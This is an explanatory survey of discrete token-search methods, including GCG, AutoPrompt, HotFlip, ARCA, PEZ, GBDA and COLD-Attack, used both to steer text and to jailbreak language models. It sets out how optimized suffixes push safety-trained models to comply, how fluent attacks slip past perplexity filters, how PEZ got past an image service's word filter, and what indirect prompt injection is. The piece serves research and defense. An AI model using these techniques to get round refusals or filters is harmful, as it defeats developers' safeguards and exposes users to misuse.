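# Discrete search in language models: methods shared by text steering and jailbreak attacks

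## One search problem with two uses

Discrete search, also called discrete optimization, is the automatic search for a sequence of tokens that scores well on some measure. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes, and the search can only replace whole tokens. Some people use discrete search to make a model's output contain certain words or keep a certain tone. Others use it to find a prompt that makes a model better at a task, such as sorting customer complaints. Others look for text that makes a model give help its developer trained it to withhold, either to misuse the model or to find the weakness before someone else does. The methods overlap heavily because the underlying mathematical problem is nearly the same.

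### From tokens to probabilities

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, while picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling.

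The model's direct output is a set of logits, raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing, as the course notebook Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* sets out:

p(v | x) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u)

Here x is the text so far, z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.33, the logit of "all" is about 0.29 higher than the logit of "the".

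The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Such products shrink fast, so researchers usually work with the negative logarithm, which here is 1.08. This is the most common example of a loss, a number that measures how far a text is from what the searcher wants, so lower is better. Dividing the 1.08 by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives the perplexity, about 1.7. This means the model was roughly as uncertain as if there had been 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity, so some defenders use perplexity to filter out suspicious inputs.

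### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A model trained only to continue internet text picks up abilities that its developer may not want to offer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual remedy in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Developers first train the model further on a smaller set of ideal responses. People then compare alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. After this, the model usually refuses dangerous requests, replying that it cannot help.

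A refusal is a string of tokens that safety training has made very probable. The unwanted answer keeps some probability too, because softmax never assigns a token zero probability, and a different input can raise it. A jailbreak is an input that raises it enough to get help the model would normally refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for example by translating the request into a language that is rare in the training data or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many leading models now resist most of the familiar tricks, but people keep finding new ones. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. This requires specific examples of failure, so defenders also need a supply of working attacks.

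Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that a chatbot receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. The sequence begins with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. It also includes the user's message and, if the assistant browses the web or reads email, whatever it has fetched. NIST attributes many security flaws to this mixing and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in database software. Someone who controls a web page can hide instructions in it that override the user's request, often harming the user. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from cases where the user types the overriding instructions.

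Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a stated judge finds that the attack got the forbidden result. The judge may be a person, a simple text match or another model. The choice of judge matters a good deal because nobody has a clean formal definition of a "harmful" response, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder* (2025) points out. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects developers' figures for the success rate of prompt injection within ten attempts. These rates fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

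How someone can search depends on how much of the model they can see. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or none and can only send queries through the ordinary interface. For discrete search, the main practical difference is whether the searcher has the weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights let a searcher compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes slightly. Otherwise the searcher has only inputs and outputs, though some services also return probabilities or let users add a bias to chosen logits. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, so a searcher who cannot see inside the target may search on such a model instead, as a surrogate, and hope that the result also works on the target.

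### The common formula

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of search, write the problem in one line:

t* = argmin over t ∈ T of Σᵢ L( M(pᵢ ⊕ t ⊕ sᵢ), yᵢ )

M is the model, and t is the token sequence that the searcher may change. The fixed texts before and after t are pᵢ and sᵢ, either of which may be empty, and ⊕ joins texts end to end. L is the loss, yᵢ is the result the searcher wants for the i-th input, and the sum is over all inputs. T is the set of allowed sequences, such as all sequences of at most 20 tokens or all sequences of ordinary English words. The best sequence, t*, has the lowest total loss of any in T.

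If someone wants a model to answer the request "Name a fruit" with "Kumquat", the loss is the negative log probability of "Kumquat" given the request with t attached. At an initial probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. A t that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.7. The calculation is the same whether the target string is a fruit or the first words of an answer the developer wanted the model to refuse to give.

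The uses differ mainly in where t sits.

| Use | Place of t | What stays fixed | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | In the output, after the prompt | The prompt | How improbable the output is, plus any requirement it breaks |
| Prompt optimization | In the prompt, alongside each task input | The task inputs and their right answers | Mistakes on the task |
| Attack | In a trigger added to a request, often as a suffix | The request and the system prompt | How improbable a compliant answer is |

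The first row does not fit the formula exactly. Ben-Tov and Sharif define it for a model's input text, but in constrained decoding t is the output text, so the loss has to score t itself. Many decoding methods also choose the output one token at a time and never compare whole sequences.

The other two rows fit without changes, and in both the sum over inputs is there to find text that works on many inputs. A person tuning a prompt wants one instruction, or one set of worked examples, that helps on many different inputs. Jurafsky and Martin mention DSPy, a program that picks the examples that most improve a model's score on a set of trial questions. An attacker may want one suffix that works on many different requests, which researchers call a universal trigger.

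The losses differ more than the formula suggests, though. Someone tuning a prompt for a task with known answers can count the correct outputs, but an attacker seldom has a correct answer to aim at and so needs a substitute. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain that they did not use a complete forbidden answer as the target string because many different answers would do and a full answer fits only one request. They instead targeted an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, expecting the model to continue complying. Targeting only the word "Sure" would have been riskier, because a trigger that changes the subject and asks for a joke also makes "Sure" likely. A low loss is therefore only indirect evidence that an attack has worked, and someone still has to judge the full response.

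### Why nobody can try everything

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to test them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words would still leave 10⁶⁰ combinations, which is also too many to test.

Even a modest version of this search takes a lot of computation. Suppose the searcher already has a 20-token sequence and wants the best single swap. With 32,000 tokens to try at each of the 20 positions, there are about 640,000 candidates, and each one needs its own run of the model. Guessing does not help much either. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that the prompts that produce a given rare behaviour are sparse.

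Pixel brightness is continuous, so a pixel at 0.50 can move to 0.51 and still be valid. An attacker who wants an image classifier to mistake a cat for a dog can use one gradient computation to find a useful direction for every pixel, shift all the pixels slightly that way, and repeat. NIST lists the direct use of gradient methods as the advantage of images for attackers.

Tokens can't be changed in such small steps. Each token is identified by a number, but tokens with consecutive numbers, such as 4,117 and 4,118, are not necessarily similar. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient generally leads to a point that matches no token, so nobody can type it into a chat window. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the earlier failure of automatic attacks to this discreteness. Researchers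 have found two main ways to use gradients despite it. The greedy coordinate gradient method uses the gradient to select which whole-token swaps to test. Continuous relaxation replaces each token with a vector of adjustable numbers, improves the numbers by ordinary gradient steps and converts the result back into words.

The output is also discontinuous. Under greedy decoding, a slight change in the probabilities either leaves the chosen token as it was or switches it to another, so a test of whether the model produces exactly the wanted text has no useful gradient. Jones and colleagues instead raise the log probability of that text, which changes smoothly and increases with partial progress. They also show that greedy decoding will produce the whole text once its probability is at least one half. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, none of which is greater than one,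 so each must be at least one half, and no other token can be more probable at any step.

### One more constraint

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, state the link between steering and attacking most exactly. They start from controllable text generation, the field that studies how to make generated text meet requirements of style, content or form. They write each requirement as a function cᵢ that equals 1 if a text y meets it and 0 if it does not. The task is then:

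Find y such that cᵢ(y) = 1 for i = 1, …, m

In their version, c₁ requires y to be a successful attack and c₂ requires it to be fluent. The remaining functions may require a certain sentiment, set of keywords or position in a longer text. Without c₁, the problem is ordinary controllable generation, such as writing an invitation that reads well (c₂), mentions Thursday (c₃) and sounds cheerful (c₄). If a particular model must also begin its reply to the invitation with "Kumquat" (c₁), the problem has the form of a controllable attack.

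Guo and colleagues conclude that existing generation algorithms apply directly to attacks if the attacker adds the success condition, c₁. As a proxy for success, they raise the probability of an agreeing answer, as Zou and colleagues did. They adapted one generation algorithm, COLD, to three familiar writing tasks, each with c₁ added: continuing a request fluently, rewording it without changing its meaning, and fitting text between the request and a later instruction. The other constraints also help an attacker, since fluent text gets past perplexity filters and a reworded request has no suffix for a defender to cut off.

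The correspondence holds only for the statement of the problem. A checker can decide whether a text meets c₂ to cₘ from the text itself, perhaps with the help of a language model, but checking c₁ requires running the target model on the text and judging the reply. If the developer retrains the target, c₁ changes and the other constraints do not. The notation also doesn't indicate how rare texts that meet all the constraints are. There may be many for a weakly protected model and almost none of reasonable length for a better protected one.

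There is also a choice about which text to control. Guo and colleagues place their constraints on the attack text, and contrast this with a view they attribute to Jones and colleagues, in which an attack means controlling the output so that it is unsafe. The contrast is somewhat sharper than the earlier work supports. Jones and colleagues search for a prompt x and an output o together:

maximize φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

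Here f(x) is the model's greedy continuation of the prompt x, and φ scores the pair. One of their scores rewards a French prompt with an English continuation, so it constrains both the prompt and the output. They stress that an audit uncovers what a fixed model already does, whereas controllable generation, in their account, changes what a model produces.

In an October 2023 blog post, *Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, wrote that attacking a language model is essentially a matter of controlling it to output a certain type of unsafe content (Weng, 2023). The post refers readers to Weng's earlier survey of controllable generation. This description of the goal is right, but the means can differ. Someone who steers text during decoding can change how the model picks each token, while someone attacking a commercial chatbot can usually change only the input.

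Four parts of the common formula can change: the model, the loss, the search procedure that looks for the minimum, and the allowed set. Ben-Tov and Sharif divide their toolkit almost the same way, into the model, the loss, the optimizer, and the input texts and targets. A user can replace one component and keep the others. For example, a search procedure from the jailbreak literature can look for a prompt that reproduces a given picture if the user changes the loss. The parts are not fully independent. A smaller allowed set can rule out gibberish, but it may also rule out the lowest-loss sequences. A search procedure that needs gradients works only on a model that exposes them, and the toolkit raises an error if a user tries to combine it with any other model.

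## Swapping tokens by gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, is the best-known search procedure for jailbreaks. It uses one gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible one-token swap, then runs the model to check a few hundred of them. Before jailbreaks became a problem, researchers had used most of its parts to fool news classifiers, extract facts from models and audit models for rare failures.

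### Estimating every swap at once

The estimate depends on writing each token as a one-hot vector. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this vector has 32,000 entries, with a 1 in the token's own place and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the model's embedding table gives the token's usual embedding, so the model's output doesn't change. But the loss is now a smooth function of all 32,000 entries, so its gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the text.

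Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. If the loss were a straight-line function of the entries, the change would be:

L(after) − L(before) ≈ g(b) − g(a)

Here g(v) is the gradient of the loss with respect to entry v at that position. If g(b) is −0.5 and g(a) is 0.4, the predicted change in loss is −0.9. The estimate is called first-order because it uses the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature.

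The estimate takes very little compute. A forward pass computes the loss from the text, and a backward pass computes the gradients from the loss. One forward pass and one backward pass give g for every token at every position, which covers all 640,000 possible swaps in a 20-token text.

Take the request "Name a fruit" again, with "Kumquat" as the target string and a short suffix that the searcher may change. The current loss is 2.0, so the probability of "Kumquat" is e^−2.0, or 0.135. The searcher looks at three swaps:

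| Swap | Predicted change | True change | New loss | Probability of "Kumquat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.9 | +0.2 | 2.2 | 0.111 |
| Second | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.223 |
| Third | −0.1 | −0.05 | 1.95 | 0.142 |

Going by the gradient alone would mean making the first swap, which lowers the probability. Running the model on all three texts shows that the second is best, raising the probability from 0.135 to 0.223.

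The first estimate fails because the gradient measures only the slope at the old token, while a swap goes all the way to the new one. For example, the loss might change by −0.9d + 1.1d² as d goes from 0 at the old token to 1 at the new one. It would then be about 0.18 lower halfway along, where no token exists, but 0.2 higher at the new token. Jones and colleagues make the general point that first-order estimates get worse with distance, and two tokens' embeddings can be far apart.

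The gradient is still useful for making a shortlist. It didn't rank the best of the three swaps first, but it had the right sign for two of them. If the good swaps usually rank in the top few hundred, the searcher can test only those.

### From news stories to facts

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the one-hot estimate to fool a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. The classifier read text character by character, so they swapped characters, looking for the swap with the largest predicted increase in the loss on the correct topic. In one case, changing a single letter of "mood" in a story about the South African township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

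To combine several changes, the attack used beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions at each step. It scored a series of changes by adding up the predicted increases in loss, computing a new gradient after each change, rather than measuring the true loss of every alternative. These estimates were good enough for this problem, perhaps because any wrong topic counted as a success. Even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in its mistake, the attack worked on more than 90% of the stories tested.

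Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the attack to make a classifier harder to fool. The estimate took so little computation that they could generate new misleading stories throughout training. Training on these stories cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3% and slightly lowered the error rate on ordinary stories, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on random character changes lowered the attack's success rate only to 95.6%.

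A HotFlip attack is specific to one text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short trigger that would work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, and they lowered the loss on a chosen wrong answer instead of raising it on the right one. They also added a check on the gradient's estimates. At each position in the trigger, they shortlisted the tokens with the lowest estimated loss, then used beam search to rank the resulting triggers by their true loss on the batch. Three words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

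A universal trigger does not depend on any one input, so it can reveal a general pattern in a model's behavior. Wallace and colleagues tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding a single negative word made one model label 99.4% of the true implications as contradictions. The model had apparently learned from its training data that negative words often appear in contradictions, and relied on this association instead of comparing the sentences.

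In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used almost the same search to help a model give right answers. They wanted to find out which facts were stored in BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanks. Researchers had tested this with handwritten sentences such as "Obama was born in ___", but a wrong answer might only mean that the sentence was badly worded. For each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, Shin and colleagues therefore placed five or seven trigger tokens between the name and the blank, and searched for tokens that raised the probability of the right answers on up to 1,000 known facts.

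Each AutoPrompt step changes one position in the trigger. The program shortlists k tokens by gradient, runs the model on each of the k resulting prompts to measure the true loss, and keeps the best one. This is simpler than the beam search of Wallace and colleagues. BERT's first choice was right for 43.3% of the test facts with AutoPrompt's triggers, compared with 31.1% with the handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier automatic method that used one prompt per relation.

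Some of the gain may come from information the search put into the prompt rather than knowledge already in BERT. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and the training answers from the triggers to prevent the most obvious form of this. A trigger can still favour the most common answer, and they acknowledge that their prompts often did so when the training data was unbalanced.

### Auditing the output as well

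Jones and colleagues needed a different version for their audits, which search for a prompt and an output together. Their algorithm, ARCA, also changes one token at a time and tests a shortlist exactly, but it makes the shortlist differently.

AutoPrompt's estimate is incomplete when the token to be replaced is in the output. The gradient with respect to an output token reflects how that token affects later tokens, but not how likely the token itself is given the text before it. The last output token has no tokens after it, so its gradient is zero and gives no guidance. ARCA computes the missing part exactly, using the model's next-token probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a single forward pass, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the loss.

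The second change is where the gradient is computed. HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute it at the current token, even though the replacement's embedding may be far away. ARCA computes it at several random tokens placed in that position and averages the results. Jones and colleagues conjecture that the average is less noisy and a better guide to the vocabulary as a whole.

One experiment tested the averaging alone by fixing the output in advance and searching only for a prompt that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce it. For three-token outputs, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, counting only outputs that some method had produced in at least one run. The other change mattered more when the search also had to choose the output. On a task that required a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation, ARCA reliably found examples, while AutoPrompt found none.

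### The GCG step

Zou and colleagues call GCG a simple extension of AutoPrompt. It uses neither of ARCA's changes, though they suggest that combining the two methods could improve it. In their main experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, and each step went as follows:

1. Run the model on the request and the current suffix, and compute the gradient for every one-hot entry at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
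3. Draw 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 new suffixes and compute their true losses.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from it.

The search ran for 500 steps and evaluated 256,000 candidate suffixes. Testing every possible swap at every step would have taken 320 million evaluations. The 500 gradient computations added little, since forward passes used most of the compute.

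The published algorithm keeps the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. The shortlists also ignore g(a), the gradient of the token being replaced. This doesn't affect the ranking of replacements for a single position, because g(a) is the same for all of them, but it matters when choosing which position to change. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, found that the winning swap usually replaces a token whose own gradient is positive, and used this to speed up the search.

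AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the methods on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both methods had 500 steps, 512 candidates per step and the same target strings. One task was to make the model output an exact harmful string. The other was to optimize a single suffix on 25 harmful requests that would also work on 100 new ones.

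| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| New requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| New requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

Zou and colleagues describe the effect as surprisingly large and do not derive it. A rough calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that at some point in the search, only 2 of the 20 positions have any helpful swaps, and one in ten of the shortlisted tokens at those two positions helps. AutoPrompt then has a 10% chance of picking a useful position, and otherwise wastes its whole batch. GCG draws its batch from all positions, where one shortlisted swap in a hundred helps, so a random 512 swaps have a more than 99% chance of including at least one that helps. GCG's advantage would be largest late in a hard search, when few good swaps remain. That agrees with the table,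 where AutoPrompt equals GCG on the easiest task and falls far behind on the others.

The settings may also explain part of the gap. A shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows only 256 different swaps, so AutoPrompt could not have made full use of 512 candidates unless Zou and colleagues gave it a longer shortlist.

To find one suffix that works on many requests, they add up the gradients and losses over the requests, much as Wallace and colleagues averaged over film reviews. They start with one request and add another each time the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This worked better than using every request from the start.

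### Other targets for the same search

Researchers have used this kind of search with other losses to recover prompts from pictures, study how models process text, and imitate changes to a model's internals.

The picture example came first and uses a slightly different step. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) start with an image and look for a short text that would make an image generator produce something similar. They use CLIP, a model that turns matching images and texts into similar vectors. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text's. Like GCG, their method computes each gradient at a sequence of real tokens. It then uses the gradient to adjust a set of continuous vectors, instead of testing a list of swaps as GCG does, and takes the real tokens nearest to those vectors for the next step.

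They fed the recovered texts to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and measured how similar the new pictures were to the originals. On a set of web images, texts of eight tokens scored 0.697. A popular tool that combines a captioning model with a large bank of hand-collected keywords scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens, but 0.539 when limited to eight. The recovered texts mix real words with fragments. The text for a picture of a campfire under the night sky included "milkyway" and "campfire". Longer texts always matched the image better according to CLIP, but the generated pictures did not improve beyond about 16 tokens, because the search had begun to fit quirks of CLIP that the generator did not share.

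Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG itself to find unreadable prompts that act like readable ones. They sampled 100 answers to an ordinary instruction from Vicuna-7B and searched for another prompt that made those same answers likely. The loss is the negative log probability that a jailbreak search uses, with 100 ordinary answers as the target strings. Minimizing it also minimizes an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two prompts:

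KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

Here p* is the original prompt, p is the new one, and the average is over answers d that the model gives to p*. The divergence is zero only if the model gives every answer the same probability under both prompts. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. Given the 100 answers and asked to guess the prompt, GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which reads like a fair paraphrase but was much further from the original in its effect, with a divergence of 19.4.

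GCG beat GPT-4's guess on 54 of 100 instructions when it started from arbitrary tokens, and on 92 when it started from the guess itself. Many of the twins also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4, as the judge, gave the top mark to responses from Google's Gemini Pro for 75 of 100 twins, from GPT-4 for 62 and from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zurich, tests whether a suffix found by GCG can have the same effect as a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, to push its behaviour in some direction. For example, subtracting the average activations for English text from those for German text gives a vector that makes the model answer in German. Using such a vector requires access to the model's internals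 while it generates text. The search for a suffix runs for 250 steps with 512 candidates each. Instead of targeting a string, it minimises the squared distance between the activations that the suffix produces and those that the vector would have produced, measured at the fixed formatting tokens just before the reply.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the suffixes produced German answers to 26 of 30 English prompts, compared with 27 for the vector itself and 11 for ordinary GCG. The GCG target string was the German for "Here is my answer in German". Akar tried only that one sentence, and another might have done better. The conversion also works in reverse. Akar measured how each suffix shifted the activations, averaged the shifts over the 30 prompts and added the result to the model as a new steering vector. At double strength, it produced German answers to 24 of the 30 prompts.

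A user can simply ask for German, so the result is interesting because it shows that text alone can reproduce an internal change. The match was weaker for a vector that steers a model away from refusing. On 22 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B, the suffixes avoided the usual refusal phrases 90.9% of the time, but a classifier trained to detect harmful answers labelled only 27.3% as successful jailbreaks. The vector itself scored only 50% on the same measure. A suffix can therefore imitate the activations fairly well without producing the behaviour the searcher wanted.

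### What the gibberish contains

The results are hard to read because the basic losses do not reward grammar and almost all token sequences are ungrammatical. They are not random, though, since some of the words relate to the task. AutoPrompt's trigger for the position an athlete plays included "striker", "baseman" and "defensive", and the evil twin about soil kept the words "aerate soil".

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found evil twins for 17 open models and for a small model that they trained on children's stories with a whole-word vocabulary. They then deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. One token usually mattered far more than the others. In models without chat training, it was most often a punctuation mark, while nouns were the largest group among the remaining tokens. In one twin,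 deleting the final exclamation mark changed the behaviour by 14.0 on the KL scale, and deleting the next most important token changed it by 2.6.

The readable original of the same prompt depended even more heavily on its final full stop, which scored 17.8 against 1.1 for the next token. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the last token has an outsized effect because the model predicts the next word from that point.

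Optimized prompts contain more tokens that are rare in the training data than natural language does, and they use the vocabulary more evenly. Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may get a stronger signal during the search because the model has had little training on them, but they did not test this directly.

Melamed and colleagues also conclude that most of the remaining tokens are filler with little effect. *Mask-GCG* (2025) found less filler in jailbreak suffixes. Its method, which learns during the search which tokens it can remove, classed about 83% of the suffix tokens as high-impact and could remove only 7.5% without lowering the attack success rate. The two results are not directly comparable, because Melamed and colleagues ranked tokens by how much the output changed when they deleted one from a harmless prompt. A token can look minor next to a dominant one and still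 be necessary for a jailbreak. The earlier evil-twin experiments are also evidence against the filler explanation, because replacing random tokens damaged the twins more than the original prompts.

In the 2025 study, a simple classifier could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy using only a few of a layer's activations, but it did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones. Melamed and colleagues expected optimized prompts to depend more on the activations that set them apart, so they set those activations to zero. In most layers, this affected optimized and natural prompts about equally, so the activations do not explain why optimized prompts work.

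Akar's thesis offers some evidence that a suffix does not need to be unreadable to work, at least when the goal is to get answers in German. Akar searched for a single suffix to work on many prompts, then asked GPT-5.5 to rewrite the resulting gibberish as fluent text of the same length. On Gemma-2-2B, the rewritten suffix produced German answers to 70% of new prompts, compared with 73% for the original. On Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 93% and 97%. This suggests that the gibberish still contained a recognizable request for German. But when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the suffix for Gemma-2-2B, the success rate fell to zero.

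## Turning words into numbers and back

GCG uses most of its compute to check whole-token swaps. Continuous relaxation instead follows the gradient, adjusting a vector of numbers at each position and converting the vectors back into tokens at the end. Each step needs two or three passes through the model, compared with several hundred for GCG. The conversion is difficult because vectors that work well can turn into text that works poorly.

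### Blending tokens

In the most common version, each position holds one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model receives an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

e(π) = Σ π(v) e(v)

Here e(v) is the embedding of token v, and π(v) is its probability at that position. If one token has probability 1, the result is that token's ordinary embedding. Otherwise it is a blend, such as 59% "ripe" and 41% "small", which can't be typed as text. The loss changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust every score at every position at once.

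A blend can have a lower loss than any of the tokens in it. In the earlier swap, the loss started at 2.0 and changed by −0.9d + 1.1d² as d went from 0 at the old token to 1 at the new one. The loss is lowest, at 1.82, when d = 0.41, which is a blend of 59% old and 41% new. Converting this blend to its most heavily weighted token restores the old token and its loss of 2.0.

The conversion gap, here 0.18, is the loss of the converted text minus the loss of the numbers it came from. Every real text is also a possible blend, so the lowest loss among blends can't be higher than the lowest loss among real texts and may be far lower. A very low loss before conversion is therefore weak evidence that a good text exists nearby. Rounding errors can also compound, because rounding one position changes the context for all the later ones.

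A smaller mismatch can appear when the tokens are turned into typed text. A search might produce the tokens "kum" and "quat", but the tokenizer, the program that splits typed text into tokens, might split "kumquat" differently. The attack in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by turning its tokens into text and tokenizing that text again.

People with full access to a model can skip the conversion and feed in the optimized vectors directly as a soft prompt, though a soft prompt fits only the model it was made for. Wen and colleagues compared soft prompts with real tokens on GPT-2 Large, adding a three-token prompt of each kind to a template for sorting news stories into four topics. With two training examples per topic, accuracy was 58.3% with the template alone, 70.9% with real tokens and 74.9% with a soft prompt. With four examples per topic,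 the soft prompt's lead over real tokens grew to almost six points.

### Two early methods

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, searched for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Their method, GBDA, draws random blends during the search with a formula called Gumbel-softmax:

π(v) = exp((θ(v) + g(v)) / T) / Σ exp((θ(u) + g(u)) / T)

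Here θ(v) is the adjustable score of token v, g(v) is newly drawn random noise, and T is the temperature. With this type of noise, picking the token with the highest total, θ(v) + g(v), would select each token with exactly its softmax probability. The formula replaces that pick with a smooth blend of tokens so that gradients can pass through it, and lowering T brings the blend closer to a single token. With two tokens whose totals differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of the blend at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1.

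The attack targeted classifiers, such as those that sort news by topic or judge whether reviews are positive. The loss also included terms for fluency and for similarity in meaning to the original text. After each search, the program drew texts from the distribution until one fooled the classifier. It needed several draws because the smooth loss is only an approximation, so some texts fail even when that loss is low. The attack cut the accuracy of a news classifier built on BERT from 95.1% to 2.5%.

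Such failures are more likely when the probabilities are spread out. If the most likely token at each of 20 positions has a probability of 0.9, 12% of draws contain all 20 of these tokens. If that probability is 0.5, about one draw in a million does.

PEZ, the method Wen and colleagues used to recover prompts from pictures, computes its gradients only at real tokens, but applies each step to a stored vector that it never rounds to the nearest token's embedding. This lets small steps add up. If one token is at 0 on a line and another is at 1, a stored vector that starts at 0 and moves right by 0.1 each step reaches 0.6 after six steps, and the nearest token changes. Rounding the vector after every step would send it back to 0 each time. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks with binary weights, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had worked better than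 rounding at every step.

PEZ measures the loss at real tokens, so a low loss always belongs to an actual text rather than a blend of tokens. The text can still get worse from one step to the next, so *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and kept the best-scoring prompt. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses PEZ as a baseline for learning prompts that classify images, and Akar explored it as an alternative to GCG for imitating steering vectors.

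Wen and colleagues also showed that PEZ can be misused to get around a word filter. The image service Midjourney had blocked the word "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph. The researchers barred PEZ from using that word, and it found another prompt that reproduced the photograph.

### COLD decoding

In *COLD Decoding*, Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used continuous relaxation for constrained writing. They wanted an ordinary language model to meet several requirements at once without further training, including some that depend on later text. A model that writes from left to right handles these badly. For example, to fill the blank in "The ___ has eight legs", it has to choose a word after seeing only "The".

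COLD starts with a fixed number of positions, each with a score for every token, and rates the whole sequence with an energy function:

E(y) = −Σ λᵢ fᵢ(y)

Each fᵢ measures how well the sequence y meets one requirement, and λᵢ is the weight of that requirement. Lower energy is better. The fluency term is:

f(y) = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | y before t) log q(v at t)

Here q is the softmax of the scores at position t, and p is the model's prediction for that position, given the blends before it. For a given prediction, the term is highest when q matches p. A second fluency term does the same with a model that reads right to left.

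Another term is the log probability that the model gives to the fixed text that comes next. In the example, it rewards blends that make "has eight legs" more likely to follow, so it favours "spider". The last term is a smooth count of the words or short phrases that the sequence shares with a reference, which can be a list of keywords to include or an existing sentence that the new wording should stay close to.

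The program then repeats one update:

y(n+1) = y(n) − η ∇E(y(n)) + ε(n)

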